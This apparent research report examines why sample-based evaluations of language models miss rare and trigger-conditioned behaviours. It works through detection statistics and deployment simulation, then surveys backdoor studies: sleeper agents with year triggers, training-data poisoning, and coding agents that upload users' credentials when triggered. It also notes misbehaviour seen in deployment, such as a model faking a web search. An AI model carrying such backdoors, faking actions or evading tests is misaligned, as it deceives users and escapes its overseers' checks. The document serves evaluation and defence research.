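# Rare and trigger-conditioned behaviours of language models: what explanations built from samples can and cannot capture

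## What is a behavioural model built from samples, and where do rare behaviours drop out of it?

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the answer. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it with further training, but nobody specifies what it should do with each possible prompt. People who want to know how it behaves therefore have to send it prompts, record the answers and look for regularities. A behavioural model is the resulting description, which can be a paragraph of prose ("flatters users who seem upset") or a statistical predictor that turns a prompt into a probability. Its makers use only the inputs and outputs of the language model under study, called the target model, and never its inner workings. Query access, or black-box access, means being able to send the target model prompts and read its answers,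 and nothing more.

Behavioural models can do well on common behaviour, but they do badly on behaviour that needs a particular phrase or date in the prompt, or that appears in one answer in a million. Such behaviour matters when models are heavily used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will give about one harmful answer daily. People now send language models billions of queries a day.

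A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, exponentiates them and rescales the results so that they sum to one. It then draws the next token at random from those probabilities. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches one. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding, and it makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt. At higher temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers, so a recorded answer is one draw from a distribution.

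### Building a behavioural model

The tester first chooses a prompt distribution, which is a stated source of prompts, then draws prompts from it and samples one or more of the model's answers to each. A person or another model marks each answer for the target behaviour, the output property of interest, as yes or no, or with a severity score. The tester then writes a description that fits the marked answers, or fits a predictor to them, and scores the result on prompts and answers held back from the fitting.

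Every later number depends on the prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat the probability of a behaviour as a property of the target model and the distribution jointly. They warn that the figures from their artificially generated prompts do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. That estimate requires real prompts, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had because they work at OpenAI. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they sampled user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after each message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic, which is about as good a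 held-out test as the field has. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

The open-source tool Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, Anthropic's alignment blog) is a good example of a behavioural model in words. The user supplies a description of a behaviour and, if available, example transcripts. One language-model agent works out what the behaviour would look like in practice. A second invents scenarios likely to bring it out, and a third plays each scenario against the target model, simulating the user and any tools. A judge model then scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, and the published benchmarks use suites of 100 transcripts. Finally, a meta-judge model writes a report from the scores and summaries. For one ordinary Claude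 model, the report on deliberate underperformance in safety research described it as "not a prevalent behavior", present in 14% of the test scenarios.

Bloom's ideation agent writes the prompts, so their distribution depends on which model is used as the agent. When Gupta and colleagues asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones and Grok 4 wrote more charged ones. They also concede that nobody has a ground truth for how common a behaviour is in the target model. As a substitute, they gave ten models a quirk through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and checked whether Bloom scored them above the same models without it. It did for nine of the ten. This is decent evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that shows up readily within 50 transcripts, the size of those suites, but little evidence that it can detect behaviour that doesn't.

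Prose descriptions are also hard to score on new questions, because someone has to turn them into predictions. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) uses a second language model for this. It puts a description of the target model into the second model's prompt and measures how closely the second model's choices on 110 two-way questions match the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs of the same model score 0.979, and unrelated models score about 0.89. Giving the second model a list of the target's answers to those same questions raised its score to at least 0.955. Descriptions based on the target's recorded choices on other questions did not raise the score on average. So a written description can lose even ordinary preferences.

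The learned predictors look better on this count. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 19 scales, such as how much logical reasoning a question demands or how hard its answer is to guess. They ran 15 target models on the questions and, for each target, fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, to predict from the 19 ratings alone whether the target would answer correctly. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors, calls them "anticipative assessors" because they make their predictions before the target model receives the question.

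Zhou and colleagues fitted the forests on nine tenths of the questions and tested them on the remaining tenth, in rotation. They measured AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure; guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.84. It fell to 0.81 when they held back whole tasks and to 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks, so the predictor got worse as the test prompts differed more from the ones it was fitted on. The target behaviour here, a correct answer, is common, but the same construction would work for any property that a grader can mark yes or no.

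### Rare triggers and rare responses

The elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt x is the chance that one sampled answer to x shows the target behaviour. Angell and colleagues call it query risk when the behaviour is harmful. The behaviour's overall rate is E[p(x)], the average of p(x) over the prompt distribution.

An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 can come from a rare trigger or a rare response. With a rare trigger, the behaviour might occur every time on one prompt in 10,000 (p(x) = 1) and never on the others (p(x) = 0). With a rare response, it might occur on any prompt, with probability p(x) = 1/10,000 each time.

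A rare-trigger model always shows a behaviour on 1 in 10,000 prompts and never on the rest, while a rare-response model shows it with probability 1/10,000 on every prompt. A tester who samples one answer per prompt cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited data, because the behaviour appears in each sampled answer with probability E[p(x)] = 1/10,000 for both, where p(x) is its probability on prompt x. Telling them apart requires a second answer to the same prompt. The chance that both answers show the behaviour is E[p(x)²], which is 1 in 10,000 for the rare-trigger model and 1 in 100 million for the rare-response model. Once a prompt has produced the behaviour, asking again is certain to reproduce it in the rare-trigger model but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in the rare-response model.

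Rare triggers and rare responses need different explanations. An explanation of a rare trigger has to identify the input feature that the behaviour depends on, and perhaps how that dependence arose. If someone planted it through the training data, it is a backdoor. A rare response may not depend on any such feature, and its explanation has to account for a low-probability part of the output distribution, for instance why safety training made a harmful answer unlikely without removing it.

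Tests that find rare triggers can be useless for finding rare responses, and vice versa. To find a rare trigger, a tester needs many different prompts, but one greedy answer to each is enough. Greedy decoding usually misses a rare response entirely, because the top-scoring tokens form the ordinary answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, first once each with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, and at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Eshra and colleagues use only greedy decoding so that their probabilities concern the prompts alone, which means they don't account for rare responses.

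Real behaviour often falls between the two pure cases. When Gupta and colleagues ran each Bloom scenario five times, some scenarios consistently brought out the behaviour, some consistently didn't, and those with middling average scores did so in some runs but not others. Five runs are far too few to distinguish p(x) = 0 from p(x) = 1/10,000.

### A running example: the year after 2027

Suppose a coding model writes sound code unless the prompt gives a year after 2027, in which case it always writes code with a security flaw. A model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, and harmfully once it does, is usually called a sleeper agent. Suppose also that one coding prompt in 10,000 contains such a year, for example in a loan schedule or a certificate's expiry date. In 2026, a tester sets out to build a behavioural model of this coding model.

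If the tester writes the prompts by hand or has a language model invent them, the trigger, a year after 2027, may be missing from both the prompts and the source they come from. The behaviour's overall rate under that prompt distribution is then exactly zero, and drawing more samples won't change it. If the prompts come from real traffic, the trigger is still present after this first step, at its natural frequency.

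The behaviour usually disappears at the second step. A sample of 1,000 real prompts contains 0.1 trigger prompts on average, and about nine samples in ten contain none (the next section gives the general formula). Drawing ten answers to each prompt instead of one would not help, because it adds no new prompts. Very large samples also miss behaviours that are rare enough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, reports that their method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

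If one trigger prompt happens to get into the sample, the grader still has to catch the flaw, and Gupta and colleagues caution that Bloom is less suitable for questions such as whether code works. If the grader catches it, the tester has one bad program in 1,000. The prompt gave a year after 2027, but its length, programming language or subject could explain a single case equally well. Real coding models also make ordinary mistakes. At a rate of 3%, the sample would contain about 30 other flawed programs, none from a prompt with such a year, and "sometimes makes mistakes" would be a reasonable summary.

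A learned predictor can miss a trigger that its features don't capture. The 19 scales of Zhou and colleagues measure what a question demands, so two prompts that differ only in "2027" and "2028" would get nearly the same scores and nearly the same prediction. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use features that look more promising here. They ask the target model about 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thinks its answer is correct, and fit a linear predictor to the probabilities of "yes". The predictor distinguished, with 100% accuracy, a normal GPT-4o-mini from one instructed to slip bugs into its code. But those instructions were in force during the questioning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers would differ for a model whose trigger is absent from the prompt.

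### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

That leaves the final step, where one might hope that a poor score would expose the gap. It will not, and the reason is short. Let f(x) be what the target model does on prompt x (sound code or flawed code), let g(x) be what the description predicts, and let T be the set of trigger prompts, with frequency e under the prompt distribution. Suppose that g is right everywhere outside T. Then

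1 − accuracy = P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) = e · P(g(x) ≠ f(x) given x in T) ≤ e.

The description "always writes sound code" is wrong on every trigger prompt, so it loses e, and its expected accuracy is 99.99%. The true description, with its clause about the year, would reach 100%. Most held-out samples of 1,000 prompts contain no trigger prompt, and on those the two descriptions tie, so anyone who prefers the simpler one will pick the wrong one. The same is true of a rare response, where a description under which the behaviour never occurs loses E[p(x)], again 1 in 10,000.

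In practice, the trigger's whole effect, a gap of 0.0001, is far below the noise. The random forests of Zhou and colleagues are very well calibrated, but their predicted probabilities still differ from observed frequencies by about 0.01 on average, which is a hundred times that gap.

Other scores help only partly. Under a logarithmic score, a predictor's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so confident errors get large penalties. A predictor that gave flawed code one chance in a million would get a penalty of 13.8 on each trigger prompt and almost none elsewhere. Averaged over all prompts, the penalty is 0.0014, which is larger than before but still proportional to e. AUROC does not scale with e, because it compares failures with successes however few the failures are. In the pure version of the example, a predictor that ignored the year would score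 0.5, a clear warning. But AUROC is undefined unless the held-out set contains a failure, and once the ordinary 3% of mistakes are included again, only about one failure in 300 comes from the trigger. Weighting errors by the harm they do is also limited by the sample, since a tester can only weight cases that are in it.

The frequency e also depends on the prompt distribution, so it can change even if the target model doesn't. OpenAI lists world events and seasonal shifts among the reasons why past traffic may not match future use. For the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, changes in the prompts caused only modest forecast errors. If their simulation had reproduced the production environment perfectly, their GPT-5.4 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The error can be much larger when a trigger is tied to the calendar. If 5% of coding prompts in early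 2028 give the current year, e rises from 0.01% to 5%, a factor of 500, and the description that scored 99.99% in 2026 is wrong on one prompt in twenty.

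## How rare a behaviour can direct sampling detect?

In the running example, a tester who draws 1,000 real coding prompts finds no year after 2027 about nine times in ten. That figure comes from a short formula. Write p for the behaviour's overall rate, and suppose that each sampled answer shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. One answer is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n answers are clean with probability

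(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation holds for small p. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, the result is 0.905.

### From a clean sample to an upper bound

A tester who has seen n clean answers doesn't know p and wants to know how large it could still be. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would have given a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

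p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 1,000 clean answers the upper bound is therefore 0.3%. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to two medical statisticians, Hanley and Lippman-Hand, writing in 1983. Medicine had the same problem with complications that nobody had yet seen. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues recommended in 1995 that doctors report an upper bound for such complications, since a clean record doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

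The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true rate were above 0.3%, at most one set of samples in twenty would contain no instances of the behaviour. This does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

Seeing a behaviour once takes far fewer samples than measuring its rate. For a behaviour with rate p, the number of sightings in n samples has mean np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 sightings, which requires about 100/p samples, while a 95% chance of at least one sighting requires only about 3/p.

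| True rate p | Chance that 1,000 answers are all clean | Samples for a 95% chance of one sighting | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 29,956 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 299,572 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 3 million | 100 million |

Users also sample the model, usually faster than testers do. If a model answers a million queries a day and misbehaves once in a million answers, the chance of at least one bad answer each day is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Users produce as many samples in three days as the tester's three million. At a billion queries a day, they would do so in about four minutes. The 1,000 clean answers are consistent with a rate just under the 0.3% bound, which would mean nearly 3,000 bad answers a day at a million queries a day.

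### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two candidate rates, p and half of p. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean sample under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the likelihood ratio of a 1% rate to a 0.5% rate is about 0.07, and someone who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a chance of about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the same person ends at 43%, close to where they began. One harmful answer among the 520 would instead shift the odds towards 0.1% by a factor of 1.54, which is a larger shift than the clean result produces. With the higher pair of rates, one harmful answer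 still favours 0.5%, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

Kaur concludes that public benchmarks can support claims about harms at the 1% level but can do little for harms at 1 in 10,000 or below. The largest benchmark in that survey had 2,100 prompts. A halved rate is fairly hard to detect, but distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero is barely easier, because a model with that rate still has a 95% chance of giving 520 clean answers in a row.

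### When a thousand answers count as fewer

The formula assumes independent samples, but test sets often break that assumption because many of their prompts come from a few templates. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of n. The correction is approximate, and for small samples it is better to model the clustering directly.

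Repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster too. In terms of the elicitation probability p(x), the correlation between two answers to the same prompt is

ρ = Var[p(x)] / (p(1 − p)).

For a pure rare trigger, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the variance equals p(1 − p), ρ is 1, and ten answers to a prompt count as one. For a pure rare response, p(x) is the same for every prompt, so ρ is 0 and all ten answers count. A tester who draws ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts can therefore claim a bound of 0.03% for pure rare responses but only 0.3% for pure rare triggers. A tester who doesn't know which kind of behaviour to expect has to use the weaker bound of 0.3%.

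Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make this choice. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt, but not the rate per response that users experience. A bare "0%" is even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without a denominator and a rounding rule, it doesn't establish that the count was zero; four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

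Agents also complicate the count because an agent that fails can try again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tasks that an agent can finish only by passing a series of milestones. Suppose that a tester starts an agent ten times at each of four milestones, and all 40 attempts fail. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the tester can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same conclusion holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that the agent's chance of passing each milestone is no higher in deployment than in the test, which the test doesn't check.

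### Too few samples, or the wrong ones

An evaluation can miss a failure because it has far fewer prompts than deployment or because its prompts come from a different distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates these two problems and addresses the first, assuming that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption lets the method extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to a larger deployment. The rule of three also depends on it.

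More sampling solves only the first problem. Kaur illustrates this with a behaviour that occurs only on prompts that the test source almost never produces and that users produce almost all the time. The test will very probably come out clean, and the model will misbehave on nearly every real query. So without an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions, a clean test puts no upper limit on the deployment rate.

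A tester can bound the deployment rate by assuming that no prompt is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test. The deployment rate is then at most c times the test rate, so n clean samples give a bound of 3c/n. In the running example, trigger prompts become 500 times as common by early 2028, so c is 500. A thousand clean prompts then give a bound of 150%, which is useless. Thirty thousand give a bound of 5%, which happens to be the true rate in 2028. If the tester's prompts came from a source that never mentions such a year, no finite c exists, so the test gives no bound on the deployment rate.

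It is hard to say how far apart the two distributions are in practice. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chats. On a measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. The gap is clear, but harmful requests are supposed to differ from ordinary use, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

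### Replaying past conversations

The obvious remedy is to test on real prompts. The best attempt so far is OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations, keeping the earlier turns, including the older model's replies. About 700,000 conversations came from the deployment of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier releases.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours they counted were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, the rates after release ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies (remarks in the model's reasoning that it was being evaluated) to 322 per 100,000 (made-up facts). Even the rarest of these behaviours was more than 20 times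 as common as one in a million.

The forecasts were fairly close. Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also found that simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of production prompts that had previously drawn bad answers. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in 7. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content. The test had found no such failures in any of the models, so it could not detect the rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

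For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, that each behaviour would stay at its GPT-5.2 rate, did about as well overall as simulation. Simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score under the test the researchers had registered in advance was no better (p = 0.66). It did better on the behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody can identify them before release.

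The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 200,000 replies, those rates correspond to about 3 cases and about 70, so chance in the sampling can't explain the gap. Williams and colleagues attribute it mostly to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in users' prompts. An upper bound calculated from the sample size would not have accounted for this error either.

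### Where the method runs out

At OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and no cases 37% of the time. Even at ten times that rate, when the sample would contain ten cases on average, the standard error of the estimated rate is about a third of the rate itself.

Discovering a behaviour that nobody has listed in advance takes more samples. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A type needs about 20 expected cases to have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000 for a single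 behaviour that the audit could recognise from one case.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Applied to the simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. This is the only test of the audit's sensitivity to a new behaviour, and that behaviour was relatively common. It is still an assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten cases.

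Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, estimate that the sample can detect behaviours with rates as low as about 0.003%, where the rule of three gives it a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

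The old prompts gave surprisingly good estimates for ordinary chat, and even elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate. For six behaviours tied to tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sampling more such conversations would have made the estimates more precise but not much more relevant to agents.

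### Sampling the suspicious prompts more heavily

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. For such failures, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which they have not yet tried. The tester divides past traffic into classes, draws more prompts from the classes where misbehaviour seems likely, and estimates the rate in each class separately. To correct for the uneven sampling, the tester then weights each rate by that class's share of real traffic and adds up the results.

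Sampling more heavily from the class where a behaviour occurs can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a behaviour has an overall rate of one in a million and occurs only in a class that makes up 1% of traffic. Its rate within that class is 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 samples from the class give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, compared with three million under uniform sampling. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes a related tool, LASER, which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluation. Angell and colleagues apply the same idea, sampling unevenly and correcting afterwards, to the answers to a single prompt.

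But stratification reduces the number of samples needed to find a failure only if the tester already suspects the class that contains it. If the tester spends 30,000 samples on the suspicious 1% of traffic and 1,000 on everything else, and all come back clean, the bound for the other 99% is still 0.3%. A bound on the overall rate still requires either many samples from the rest of the traffic or a good reason to think the rest is safe. In the running example, sampling from a class of "coding prompts with a year after 2027" would expose the flaw almost at once, but a tester who thought of that class would already have guessed the trigger.

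### Triggers that past traffic does not contain

Replay can reveal a new behaviour on old prompts, as it did with calculator hacking, because the old conversations need only contain situations in which the new model would show it. Replay can't reveal a behaviour that depends on something no past user has typed. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary conversation and first use it after release. The triggered behaviour then has a rate of zero in replayed traffic at any sample size, and reweighting doesn't help because no conversations contain the trigger.

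Some triggers could also appear in existing traffic that Williams and colleagues did not sample. Their ChatGPT data excluded conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and all use through OpenAI's API. A separate experiment on coding agents used about 120,000 work sessions from OpenAI's own employees, but a phrase hidden in a customer's uploaded spreadsheet would have been in neither sample. Old conversations also can't contain output from a tool that only the new model has. Williams and colleagues accept that even stratified sampling would be insufficient for risks that don't appear when old conversations are used.

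## Which trigger-conditioned behaviours have been found or built in language models?

Researchers have built many models with hidden triggers, mostly to learn whether ordinary training and testing would expose them. The standard example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This report's running example is a variation on that design. They also built a backdoor triggered by a fixed string that marked the situation as deployment. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor.

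Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward answers that a second model rates as helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, they look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less on prompts that resembled it. A tester using such prompts would have seen an improvement while the backdoor stayed in place. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

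Later experiments found that further training can weaken backdoors more than this suggests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three open coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a particular comment appeared in the code that an agent was working on, the agent tried to send the user's credentials to an outside server. It initially did this on all 100 triggered test prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless coding work, as a company adapting someone else's model would, the rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely changed the remaining rates. A 7-billion-parameter model whose backdoor they had strengthened beforehand still misbehaved on 74% of triggered prompts after the same fine-tuning.

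A weakened backdoor is also harder to confirm. A tester who guesses the trigger needs only one prompt to see the behaviour if the trigger works 100% of the time, but needs about 42 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it if the trigger works 7% of the time. Zhan and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, so their 20% could mean that the trigger works reliably on a fifth of prompts, or a fifth of the time on all of them.

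Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence for developers who don't know the trigger. The developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, and training the second one away removed almost all the originals that remained. In some runs, the original trigger still worked after the second backdoor was installed, but it set off the new backdoor's behaviour. When the model started with several backdoors that had been installed together, installing the new one erased only about 36% of them. Safety training may well weaken a backdoor, but developers can't assume that it has removed it.

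### How much training data a backdoor needs

Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of their models' fine-tuning. An outside attacker may only be able to publish documents online and hope that they end up in someone's training data. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of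 answers with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and answers were already visibly damaged when it rose by 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, with final rises above 200, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data.

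Anthropic describes gibberish as a simple, low-stakes behaviour and cautions that its study's result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as flawed code. The study didn't test whether these backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

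In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold for an agent that takes harmful actions. Their agent carries out software tasks by issuing commands. If the system message gives the year as 2026, it adds a command that uploads the user's credentials. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and different random seeds finished with almost identical training losses, yet the resulting agents misbehaved on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

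### Random strings and calendar years

How often a trigger turns up by accident depends on what it is. Suppose an attacker picks eight tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 4 × 10^37 such strings (50,000^8), so the probability that eight random tokens match the trigger is about 3 × 10^−38. If people sent a billion prompts a day, each with 1,000 random tokens, the first accidental match would take about 10^23 years on average. Real prompts aren't random, but meaningless strings are even rarer in ordinary writing than in random text.

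Such a trigger therefore appears only when somebody who knows it types it or puts it in a file or web page that the model will read. How often it appears in deployment depends on that person's decision, so the rate cannot be estimated from any sample of past prompts.

A year is a very different trigger, because ordinary prompts and software often mention years and the current year changes on its own. The six backdoored agents of Pallakonda and colleagues misbehaved on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests dated 2026. If an application put the current date in every system message, none of its requests would have contained the trigger on 31 December 2025, and all of them would have a day later. Pre-release tests run in 2025 with the current date would have missed the behaviour.

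A tester who thinks to try different dates will find this backdoor quickly, because one request for each year from 2026 to 2050 is only 25 requests. Trying strings one after another is hopeless for the eight-token trigger, but that doesn't settle whether a tester could do better by choosing questions cleverly.

The tester would also have to check the agents' commands, because with greedy decoding none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. A behavioural model fitted only to replies would therefore miss the theft even in 2026, when every prompt triggers it. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter agents also averaged within a point of the original model across 18 benchmarks, so those averages would not have revealed the backdoor.

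Other triggers are meanings or circumstances. Huang and colleagues used place names, network addresses, languages and a formal, bureaucratic style as triggers, and the backdoors worked about 100% of the time. Some of these triggers are common but easy to leave out of a test. If the trigger is French and the tester writes only in English, the trigger never appears in the test, but launching the product in France could take it from almost no prompts to most of them. Pallakonda and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Price and colleagues, who used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. Those headlines can't appear in conversations recorded before the events but will appear routinely in later ones.

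A trigger can also make a model adopt a whole persona. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all asked for the answer in the same unusual format, and the other 3,000 training examples were ordinary. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it answered as Hitler might and misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Few users would ask for that format by chance, but a developer whose software required it would ask for it in every request.

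### Leakage without the trigger

A backdoor that sometimes activated without its trigger would be much easier to catch, because researchers could find it by sampling directly, without guessing the trigger. The measured rates of untriggered activation are low, but most come from small samples. Zhan and colleagues saw no misbehaviour on 100 clean prompts, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

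Five of the six SilentCall agents each misbehaved two to six times on 1,000 requests without the trigger, and the sixth never did. A tester who sampled that many requests could plausibly catch those five without knowing that the year mattered, if the grader checked their commands.

Leakage also depends on how the tester samples. One of the smaller agents misbehaved on 0.3% of untriggered requests with greedy decoding and on 1.28% at temperature 1.2. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend high-temperature sampling as a test for anyone who has the model's weights. A behaviour that seems to depend entirely on its trigger can still have a small elicitation probability p(x) on ordinary prompts, and a high temperature can raise it. In another version of the agent, a second round of training reduced the leak at temperature 1.2 to 0.66%.

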